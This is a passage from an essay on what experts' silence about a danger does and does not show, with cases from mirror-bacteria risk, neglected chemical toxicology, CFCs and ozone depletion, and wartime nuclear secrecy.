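The first sustained look at the danger came from outside all these fields. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt was known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and for urging scientists to be cautious about using them.

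Esvelt read about microbial growth, predators and immunology, and grew more worried as he learned more. He was not an expert in most of these subjects, so he started calling people who were. One night in February 2022, as Ornes tells it, he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping that Relman would tell him what he had missed. Instead, Relman was troubled. Back in California he read further and consulted leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, hoping that one of them had already considered the idea and found a flaw. None had, and Relman said that "something about it was new to every person."

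As far as Relman could find out, then, the fields were quiet because nobody had examined the danger, not because somebody had dismissed it.

He and Szostak then worked with a group of researchers, including Adamala, to see whether they could make a sound argument that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. The effort became more formal through late 2023 and early 2024, as the group presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, also visited Glass and went through the arguments and counterarguments with him. Glass at first thought the threat could not be real, but by the end he felt ill, because his own work of the past 20 years might be helping to bring the catastrophe about. Adamala told Zadeh that her change of mind was "very gradual".

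In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues published their conclusions in the journal Science, alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that others had considered the dangers of mirror life but nobody had completed a thorough analysis. Most had been sceptical at first, but the group now thought mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences and predators. They could not rule out a bacterium that spread across many ecosystems and killed a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

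The group is credible partly because several members were arguing against their own projects. Adamala had held one of the NSF grants, and the laboratory of another author, the biochemist Michael Kay, had described a mirror-image organism as its ultimate goal. Researchers have little to gain by exaggerating the risks of work they hope to do. The group also had the specialists that the 2019 workshop lacked. The J. Craig Venter Institute's announcement listed experts in immunology, plant disease, ecology and evolutionary biology.

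The method had weaknesses too. The people who led the search for a mistake were already worried, and we cannot tell from the 38 signatures how many of the experts they consulted remained unconvinced. Much of the early money came from a funder that looks for catastrophic risks, and Zadeh suggests that its concern for the very long-term future makes even improbable disasters seem urgent. The funder's priorities help explain why somebody finally looked into the danger, but they do not settle whether the biological claims are correct.

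More seriously, the experts were testing the hypothesis by argument, because no mirror bacterium exists to experiment on. Much of the case extrapolates from single molecules to a whole organism. The words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report, according to McCarty and Moorhouse. Kay said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

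### What an outsider could have inferred in 2019

Suppose an outsider in 2019 wondered whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Immunologists had not raised concerns, and the American government was about to pay for the research. The outsider starts from an estimate of 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, and assumes that a mature field has a 10 per cent chance each year of taking up the question. In the 27 years since the letter from Purdue, there would have been a 94 per cent chance that somebody had looked. The silence would then lower the estimate to about 3 per cent.

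The assumed yearly chance was too high. The real chance was close to zero, so the estimate should have stayed at about 10 per cent.

The most telling of the signs visible at the time was that the 1992 warning went unanswered, though it had appeared in Science, as BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) notes. On the figures used earlier for a public warning that nobody confirms or rebuts, such a silence is about four times as likely from a field that has hardly looked as from an attentive one. An outsider who had thought the two kinds of field equally likely should have moved to odds of four to one that the field had hardly looked. Those odds are probably too high for a short letter, which was easy to overlook and which a sceptical immunologist might not have bothered to answer. Still, the silence was a reason to doubt that anyone had examined the question.

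The guest list in Virginia was another sign, because it included the people who might build the organism but not those who study what bacteria do to a host. Ethicists attended, but they depend on other people to tell them what the harms might be, and nobody there could tell them about immune receptors. Their presence could easily have misled an outsider, since it suggested that somebody was thinking about harm.

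The wording of grants could be misread in the same way. McCarty and Moorhouse report that one NSF grant was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Someone reading the word "safely" could have assumed that a safety analysis had been done. Asking to see that analysis would have been a better test than counting the experts who seemed unworried.

Calling an immunologist might not have helped, because the outsider could well have got the same confident answer that Hand first gave and later abandoned. A specialist's quick reply to a new question draws on general knowledge of the field, but it can sound just like the result of an investigation.

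By 2023 the silence had a different cause, although outsiders could not have known. For nearly three years after Esvelt and Relman met at the restaurant outside Washington, a growing number of specialists looked into the risk and became alarmed, but they discussed it mostly in small private meetings. A few weeks before publication, Glass told a security committee of synthetic biologists what was coming, but under an embargo.

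News of the warning spread unevenly, even though the New York Times covered it the day it came out. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a large synthetic biology gathering in Paris, where the chair of a panel on mirror life polled the audience. About a third had read about the subject extensively, but most had heard the term only briefly or not at all, even though they had chosen to attend the only scheduled talk on it.

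This history shows that the silence before 2022 was almost worthless as evidence of safety. The workshop had no immunologist and Relman's colleagues found the question new, and both would be true even if mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless. Whether the 2024 warning is right has to be judged on the biology.

### The critics

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He wants regulators to distinguish clearly between mirror molecules and mirror life, and fears that a broad moratorium on early research would deprive patients of useful medicines. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper that issued the warning, accepts much of this. It estimates that mirror bacteria are at least a decade away and supports continued research on mirror-image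 drugs. The remaining dispute is mainly about which intermediate steps are too close to a living cell. Zhu's objections concern how soon and how broadly to act, and they would still apply if mirror bacteria were as dangerous as the paper warns.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, disputes the danger itself. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, and natural bacteria would compete with it for the rest. He ranks mirror bacteria at "position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race.

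Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, replies that some nutrients have no handedness. One example is glycerol, which is found in animals, plants and the environment. He agrees that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural ones, but argues that their numbers would still rise if very little was killing them. A population grows when its members divide faster than they die, and the two men emphasize different rates. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium.

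Other critics doubt that the immune system would be so helpless. Some point to glycans, carbohydrates that occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in organisms that cause disease. The immune system can recognise both forms, so reversed handedness alone does not hide a molecule from it. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, adds that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies.

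These are good objections to the popular claim that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system. Adamala and colleagues made the more careful claim that mirror proteins do not "reliably" trigger important responses such as antibodies. Their supporters concede that a few of the bacterial molecules immune systems detect are not chiral, but doubt that these would set off a strong enough reaction. So the two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree about how much recognition a body needs to clear an infection. The glycan argument shows that the immune system would probably recognize mirror bacteria to some degree, but not that this would be enough to clear them.

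Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and should work against mirror bacteria. The technical report agrees that some would, including ciprofloxacin, but doubts that this would be enough even for people, because antibiotics often fail in patients whose immune systems are not working. There would be no way to treat wild plants and animals across whole ecosystems.

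Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who sits on an American government commission on biotechnology, has a different complaint, about priorities. He calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that draws attention away from measurable threats, and worries that a false alarm would make people less likely to believe later warnings. The complaint is fair if the danger is very unlikely or very distant, but it isn't evidence that the danger is either. Checking has so far cost little compared with what governments spend on known diseases.

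The authors invited other scientists to find errors, and Oehm says nobody has found one that removes the danger. Esvelt says no one has seriously tried to refute the hypothesis. The lack of a refutation since 2024 is better evidence than the silence of 2019, because specialists now know about the question and have a reason to publish if they think the warning is wrong. But this lack of a refutation counts for less if Esvelt is right that nobody has seriously tried.

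In September 2025 the US National Academies brought the two sides together for a two-day workshop. Participants' comments, collected in the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), include the remark that significant evidence for assessing the threat is missing. Their open questions cover most of the original argument: how quickly an immune system would respond, whether predators would eat mirror organisms, and whether such organisms could survive in nature.

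### Since the warning

Institutions have responded faster than evidence has accumulated. In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Nearly 100 people then signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Later that year, two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal.

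UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in a brief that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so bring it within reach of more people. In November the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which explains the science and the policy debate for officials who might meet the subject in briefings or research proposals. According to RAND's summary, scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

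An outsider should be careful about counting these as separate confirmations. Alarm from several institutions is weak evidence when they share a source, as is silence from several fields with the same blind spot. The national academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 warning and is partly funded by Coefficient Giving. Matthew Nicotra, who wrote RAND's guide with four others, had also signed the paper in Science. A funder can also refuse to pay for mirror microbes as a precaution, without forming a view on whether macrophages would detect them.

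An outsider would learn more from new experiments. BBC Science Focus reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and similar organisations are offering grants to scientists who can find out how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Researchers can do this without making a mirror bacterium or anything close to one, and the results could support Perrin as easily as the warning.

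## Why fields with the right skills leave a danger unexamined

Mirror bacteria went unexamined partly because the relevant knowledge was split among several fields. Testing industrial chemicals for harm, by contrast, is toxicologists' job. Yet in the early 1980s the US National Research Council found that nobody had done even minimal toxicity tests on 78 per cent of the most heavily produced chemicals, as Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) recall in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*. An outsider who knew only that toxicology was a large and capable field would have badly overestimated the chance that somebody had tested a particular chemical.

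### Undone science

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that is left "unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" but that social movements or other civil society groups often think is worth doing. They bring together four studies, based mostly on interviews and long periods spent with the people concerned.

Jeff Howard interviewed 27 regulators, campaigners, chemists and others about a proposal from the early 1990s to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. American and Canadian regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, after someone had shown that each one did harm. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the two governments on the Great Lakes, wanted to presume the whole class dangerous and make manufacturers argue for exceptions. There were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated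 products, by-products and breakdown products, more than any laboratory system could ever test. Howard calls testing them all "undoable science". The industry replied that chemicals differ and need judging individually. That is reasonable chemistry, but it let people assume that the untested chemicals would eventually be tested, although most of them never would be.

Gwen Ottinger studied air monitoring by residents near refineries and chemical plants, volunteering ten hours a week at two environmental groups and interviewing more than fifty people. The residents collected air in cheap devices called buckets, which fill in a few minutes and can catch the worst moments of an accident. Regulators, who wanted a general picture of air quality, sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. When residents announced that benzene had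 reached 29 times the limit, officials answered that a few minutes' air can't be compared with a long-term average. They were right, but their own measurements could not show whether short bursts of pollution made people ill, which was what the residents wanted to know.

In Britain, Sahra Gibbon studied a breast cancer charity through more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Its supporters raised money for research, much of it genetic, and very few wanted a say in how scientists used the money. Some thought interfering would be wrong. Possible environmental causes of the disease received little attention, and most of the people best placed to press for research into them did not see a gap.

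Campaigners can also stop research. Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, many of whom avoided certain topics after seeing colleagues attacked. One refused to work with primates for fear of animal rights activists. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but thought that supporters of lifelong abstinence had made the idea taboo. Kempner chose her interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so we can't infer from her results how common they are. None of the four studies was designed to find out how many research gaps conceal a real danger.

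The sociologist David Hess, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, later sorted undone science by campaigners' aims in his own book, also called *Undone Science*. Campaigners may want to end an industrial process, develop an alternative technology, reorganise an industry, or widen access to its products. Each aim has its own missing research, and only the first aim's is mainly about hazards. Raza's review of the book, *Science as Social Struggle*, gives nuclear waste as an example for the first aim and under-researched diseases as an example for the last.

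In *Undone science and social movements* (2015), Hess also classes undone science as a known unknown, meaning that somebody has noticed the gap. The term therefore leaves out dangers that nobody has yet thought of, which another sociologist, Matthias Gross, calls "nescience". An outsider can find undone science, but not nescience, by reading what campaigners ask for.

### Nine thousand articles on lead

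Grandjean and his colleagues measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention. They used a chemical database to identify the substances covered in the 78 main journals on environmental science and toxicology. Between 2000 and 2009, these journals published 119,636 articles linked to at least one substance, with 760,056 links in all. The database listed several thousand substances, but the twenty most popular environmental chemicals accounted for 12 per cent of the links. The top ten were all metals or near-metals such as arsenic.

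Thirteen chemicals were at the other end. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed them as high priorities in 2006 because industry made them in large quantities and little was known about their hazards or people's exposure to them.

| Substance | Links to articles, 2000–2009 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 9,573 |
| Lead | 8,926 |
| Mercury | 4,399 |
| PFOS, a fluorinated chemical in use for decades | 271 |
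| Triclosan, a biocide in cosmetics | 259 |
| The EPA's thirteen priority chemicals, combined | 352 |

One solvent ingredient, 1,3-dichlorobenzene, made up 242 of the 352 links, which leaves 110 for the other twelve chemicals over ten years. At least four of them had none. The counts are crude, since a link may represent a thorough review or a single measurement, and some articles may have used a different registry number for the same chemical. But copper alone had 27 times as many links as the whole priority list, and such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

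Grandjean and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term, from the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. Researchers study a substance because others have studied it. On average, about half of the articles on the top twenty substances had appeared in the latest ten years, although many of these substances were notorious long before.

In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean offers several explanations that would need different remedies. One is that most laboratories can measure metals with inexpensive equipment that became common in the 1970s and 1980s, and about a week of work can produce enough results for a paper, while a new substance may need a costly machine and a method that nobody has developed yet. Career incentives are another explanation, and better equipment would not change them. Universities reward frequent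 publication, and students who learn their supervisor's methods tend to keep studying their supervisor's chemicals.

Funders have their own reasons to prefer research on familiar hazards. A proposal on lead comes from someone with a long record, reviewers are easy to find, and the project will probably finish on time. Scientists are also taught to trust a result only after others have repeated it, so they see another study of lead as careful and a first study of an obscure solvent as speculative.

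These explanations are plausible, and Grandjean knows the field from inside and says he wrote many of the papers on lead and mercury himself. The counts cannot show which cause matters most, but they weaken one candidate. If researchers chose famous chemicals to get into prestigious journals, those journals should carry far more than their share of such work. The top third of journals had almost the same share of links to the twenty favourite chemicals (58 per cent) as of all links (56 per cent).

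Some of the concentration is also justified, because new research on a long-studied poison can save lives. People are still exposed to lead, and later research found serious harm at levels that earlier researchers had considered too low to matter.

Even so, the number of papers on a hazard measures past attention to it and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The table doesn't show that lead is thirty-odd times as dangerous as PFOS, or that a chemical with no articles is safe. The same counts affect how an outsider estimates the attention link, where the relevant figure is the chance that somebody has looked at this particular question. In a busy field, that chance may be near 1 for lead and near 0 for the compound next to it in the catalogue.

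### What manufacturers want to know

The companies that make a product often have the best data on it. *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, by Le Menestrel and Rode, reviewed cases collected by the European Environment Agency, including asbestos, benzene and leaded petrol. In nearly all of them, the companies expected to profit by carrying on. A firm interested only in profit will consider harm to others when it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or a bad reputation. A hazard that nobody has studied doesn't yet pose these risks to the firm, so a study that might confirm it looks like a cost with no return. The agency collected cases in which the danger proved real, so they don't show how often warnings are false, but they are useful evidence of how companies respond to true ones.

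Companies influence what gets studied both by controlling research and by promoting more of it. For more than forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded and carried out all the relevant research on the health effects of leaded petrol, and General Motors controlled what was released. In the late 1990s, when it was already beyond doubt that the legal exposure limit for beryllium did not protect workers, the beryllium producer Brush Wellman started more research and convened a conference that promoted the need for further studies before anyone changed the limit.

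A literature can therefore be large partly because of resistance to controls. Grandjean makes a similar point about lead and mercury, where opponents cited real or alleged uncertainties, which created demand for more papers.

A hazard sometimes costs another industry money, which gives that industry a reason to investigate. Oyster growers at Arcachon in France feared the effects of TBT, a biocide in boat paint, and backed restrictions on it. Beekeepers suspected early on that the insecticide Gaucho harmed bees. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority. An outsider can at least ask whether anybody with money would be worse off if the danger were real, and whether they would know it.

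### CFCs: a gas with nowhere to go

No industry depended on the ozone layer the way oyster growers depend on clean water. From the 1930s manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, for refrigerators and later for aerosol cans. The gases did not react with plants or animals, and *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, remarks that this "seemed like a point much in their favor". But it also raised the question of what eventually happens to a gas that nothing breaks down, and no one pursued that question for decades.

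James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, came close to asking it. He had invented a detector that could find CFCs in air at a few parts per trillion, and he used the gases as markers to test whether summer haze in the countryside came from industry. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalls finding CFCs even in air that reached Ireland from the Atlantic, and wondering whether they had crossed from America or were building up everywhere because nothing removed them. The government turned down his request for funding, but he got a semi-official place on the research ship Shackleton and measured the air from England to Antarctica. He found the CFC CCl₃F in every sample, and the total in the atmosphere was roughly equal to all that industry had ever made.

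Lovelock and two colleagues published the measurements in Nature in 1973 and commented that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard", a sentence he regretted fifteen years later. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he did not want to stir up environmentalists. He also reasoned, as quoted in Reporter-Forum's *Ein kleiner Haufen Denker*, a German magazine piece, that people could breathe or swallow most poisons indefinitely at 40 to 70 parts per trillion without harm. This was sound toxicology, but it only covered people breathing the gas at ground level.

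This was a failure to detect the danger. A highly capable scientist had studied the gases directly, and an outsider who read Nature would have found a published reassurance in place of the earlier silence. That reassurance was a single sentence about one way a chemical can do harm.

#### How chlorine destroys ozone

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, describes in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) how he came to study what happens to CCl₃F in the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission had funded his work on radioactivity since 1956. In 1973 he added the CCl₃F study to his yearly proposal, and the commission agreed, provided that he paid for it from his existing budget. Mario Molina, who had just joined the group, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither man had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

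They began with how gases normally leave the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidation destroys most molecules that contain hydrogen bonded to carbon. CCl₃F, a CFC, is colourless, barely dissolves and has no hydrogen. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 220 nanometres can break it up, but oxygen and ozone higher up absorb that light before it reaches the lower air. A CFC molecule therefore drifts, usually for decades, until it happens to rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light breaks it up.

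1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom from the molecule: CCl₃F + light → CCl₂F + Cl.
2. The chlorine atom reacts with ozone, producing chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom, now free again, returns to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Losing the free oxygen atom matters too, because it could otherwise have joined an oxygen molecule to make new ozone. The chlorine comes out unchanged. It can leave the cycle for a time by reacting with methane, but at that height it is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys roughly 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year at the time. Ozone absorbs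 much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing ozone would expose life on the ground to more of that radiation.

In the abstract of *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (Nature, 1974), Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases may stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Rowland (1987) called the paper the first detailed report on the reactions that affect these compounds after their release.

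Chemists had already measured most of the quantities that the calculation needed, and some had worked out similar cycles. Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and Harold Johnston applied the idea to exhaust from supersonic aircraft, then a subject of political dispute. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone found the chlorine cycle itself earlier in 1973, when they were thinking about volcanoes and the rockets planned for the space shuttle. A few specialists therefore knew that chlorine could destroy ozone while Lovelock was reporting a chlorine compound all over the world, but for some months nobody connected the two.

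#### From calculation to observation

In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of the CFC CCl₃F at each height closely matched the prediction, which showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke up there. Nobody had yet observed the loss of ozone that should follow.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop producing CFCs if credible scientific data showed that they threatened health, and it opposed restrictions in the meantime. It did not announce a phase-out until 1988. DuPont took the same position that Howard found among chemical regulators, that a product stays on the market until somebody proves harm. When a gas lasts for decades, it is too late to prevent much of the damage by the time harm is proved.

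The strongest evidence came unexpectedly from Antarctica, where the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s with an instrument designed in the 1920s. During the 1960s the October average was 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. By 1984 it had fallen below 200. Joseph Farman and his colleagues reported the loss in May 1985 and suggested a link with CFCs. Satellite measurements soon showed that the loss extended over the whole south polar region.

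Rowland calls this the greatest surprise in the story. Eleven years after the warning, many scientists were studying the ozone layer, but their models had not predicted where or when the worst loss would occur, or how large it would be. The 1974 calculation had left out reactions on the surface of polar clouds. Attention from a whole field had made detection more likely, but the worst loss still showed up in measurements begun for other reasons. Halley Bay's record existed because of an international geophysical research programme in 1957–58, well before anyone suspected CFCs.

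### Neglect or good judgement?

A sceptic can object that any neglected topic could be called undone science, since the definition requires only that some group outside the field wants the research. Money is limited, most conceivable studies would find little, and part of being a good scientist is knowing which ones to skip. Hess's *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (2022) describes undone science as an absence or shortage of research that campaigners could have used to support their concerns. But nobody can know beforehand whether an undone study would have supported those concerns or shown them to be mistaken.

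That paper deals with opponents of wireless electricity meters, some of whom worry about the radio waves. A physicist could reasonably give this worry a low priority, because radio waves do not have enough energy to break chemical bonds. Using terms from Gross, Frickel and colleagues recognise that campaigners may see a gap as "nonknowledge", which is worth pursuing, while researchers see the same gap as "negative knowledge", which is dangerous or not worth having. These labels describe the disagreement but do not help to settle it.

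A field's silence about a danger is reassuring only if its specialists considered the question before leaving it alone, so an outsider needs to find out, at least roughly, whether they did.

Readers can check whether a field has given a reason for leaving a danger unexamined, and whether that reason covers how the harm would occur. The physicist's point about radio waves covers one important kind of damage, though not every imaginable effect. Lovelock's point about dose did not apply to the stratosphere.

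Researchers' own preferences also help show what a field's silence means. The alcohol researchers in Kempner's study wanted to run trials of moderate drinking but held back because they feared controversy, so they clearly thought the question was worth studying. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* notes that medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected rare diseases, until patient associations drew attention to them. The reason for the neglect was often commercial. A small market reduces a drug company's return but has no bearing on whether a treatment would work.

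Another check is whether researchers' attention shifts when the reasons for it change. After the EPA published its priority list in 2006, links to the thirteen chemicals rose only from 36 a year to 39. If toxicologists had been choosing topics by likely importance, an official list of widely used and poorly understood chemicals should have had more effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because three years is a short time in research, companies may have run tests that they didn't publish in journals, and some toxicologists may have had good grounds for thinking the chemicals harmless. Links to one of the thirteen, the antibacterial triclocarban, did increase, from eight in seven years to 35 in the next four.

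The best test would be to examine a random sample of neglected chemicals properly and compare the results with those for chemicals that researchers chose for themselves. If 20 per cent of the chosen chemicals were harmful but only 1 per cent of the neglected ones were, researchers would have been choosing well, and their lack of interest in a chemical would be reassuring. If both figures were near 20 per cent, their lack of interest would be no evidence that a chemical was safe.

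Few fields have run such a test. An outsider can more easily ask how much money and work a first check would take. Molina and Rowland did theirs with two people, redirected funds and mostly published data. When a check takes so little, the possible harm is large and nobody can point to anyone who has done it, the most likely explanation is that the people who could answer the question have not thought of it.

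## When specialists know and do not say

Specialists may say nothing about a danger because they have never studied it, as when toxicologists have not tested a chemical. They can also study a danger closely, reach a firm view and keep it from the public, as the Thiokol engineers and the Bevalac committee did. Nuclear physicists did this twice in the 1940s. Outsiders could learn nothing from the first silence, but a physicist in the Soviet Union correctly guessed from the second that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

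### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from that fusion might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and so on around the planet. Another theorist, Hans Bethe, soon found reasons to think this would not happen. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory.

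Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first explosions. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger.

1. Gains: nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed that, at high enough energies, every direct hit caused a reaction. They also assumed that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it.
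2. Losses: hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons. An electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent, and the energy goes with it.
3. Comparison: the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.
4. Reaching that temperature: heating a large enough ball of air would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of bomb material. In the Hiroshima bomb, about one kilogram of uranium fissioned.
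5. A further brake: in a very large fireball, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they also wrote that the argument was complex and had too little experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable". They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously across the world.

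The government did not declassify the report until 1973, and by then the public had heard about the fear but had not seen the calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and her article mentioned a three-in-a-million chance of ignition. When a letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. Some other assessments stayed secret for much longer. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), written for Los Alamos, estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air and was cleared for release in 2024.

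In 1946, then, the attention and detection links were about as strong as they ever get, but the speech link had failed, so the public would have heard nothing whatever the calculation had shown. If the mature field in the earlier example has only a 1 per cent chance of speaking, and false alarms become rarer in the same proportion, its silence lowers a 10 per cent estimate only to 9.9 per cent.

Outsiders could learn more from what the physicists did. People who expected a test to burn the atmosphere would be very unlikely to set one off and watch from a few miles away. This reasoning works only for immediate dangers that the experts would share, so it helps little with the slow build-up of fallout that Reines was studying. Outsiders also could not use it before August 1945, because few people knew about the test until then.

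### How the fission papers disappeared

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before their governments asked them to. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and under the right conditions the reaction grows into an explosion. After news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep results on it secret, but Fermi dismissed the idea with "Nuts!"

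By early April Szilard and his friends had nevertheless persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers, and had promises of support from a laboratory in Washington and two leading British physicists. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would wait to print them. The scheme also needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Joliot refused, partly because a mistaken American press release had led his group to think the news was already out. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

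After the war began, American physicists slowly began to accept withholding results. Early in 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia also asked. The result mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and abandoned carbon for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

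In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection with bombs. Other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of scientists read fission papers before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. For instance, Glenn Seaborg's team submitted letters on the discovery of plutonium to the Physical Review, but readers had to wait until after the war for the details, according to an Inference (2021) review of a history of nuclear secrecy.

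### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, so Flerov had good reason to read American journals. No American responded in print. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a later remark by the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

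Flerov also found that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The experts around him disagreed about the urgency. A summary in the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel* records that leading Soviet scientists had rejected an earlier proposal for a uranium weapon as impractical, and that Flerov had failed to change his colleagues' minds.

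Flerov was right to infer an American bomb project from the absence of published papers, but he could have been wrong. Soviet nuclear physics had also largely stopped in 1941, because the physicists had moved to other war work. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist. The timing of the American silence made his conclusion stronger. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flerov had worked, dates the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940. The United States was at peace until December 1941, so war work is a poor explanation for the first year and a half.

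Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had already delivered a British report that a bomb was feasible. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived by a different route.

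### Steady silence and sudden silence

Flerov reversed the usual argument from silence by taking a lack of news as a sign that something was happening. He could do so because researchers in the field had published freely before the silence began.

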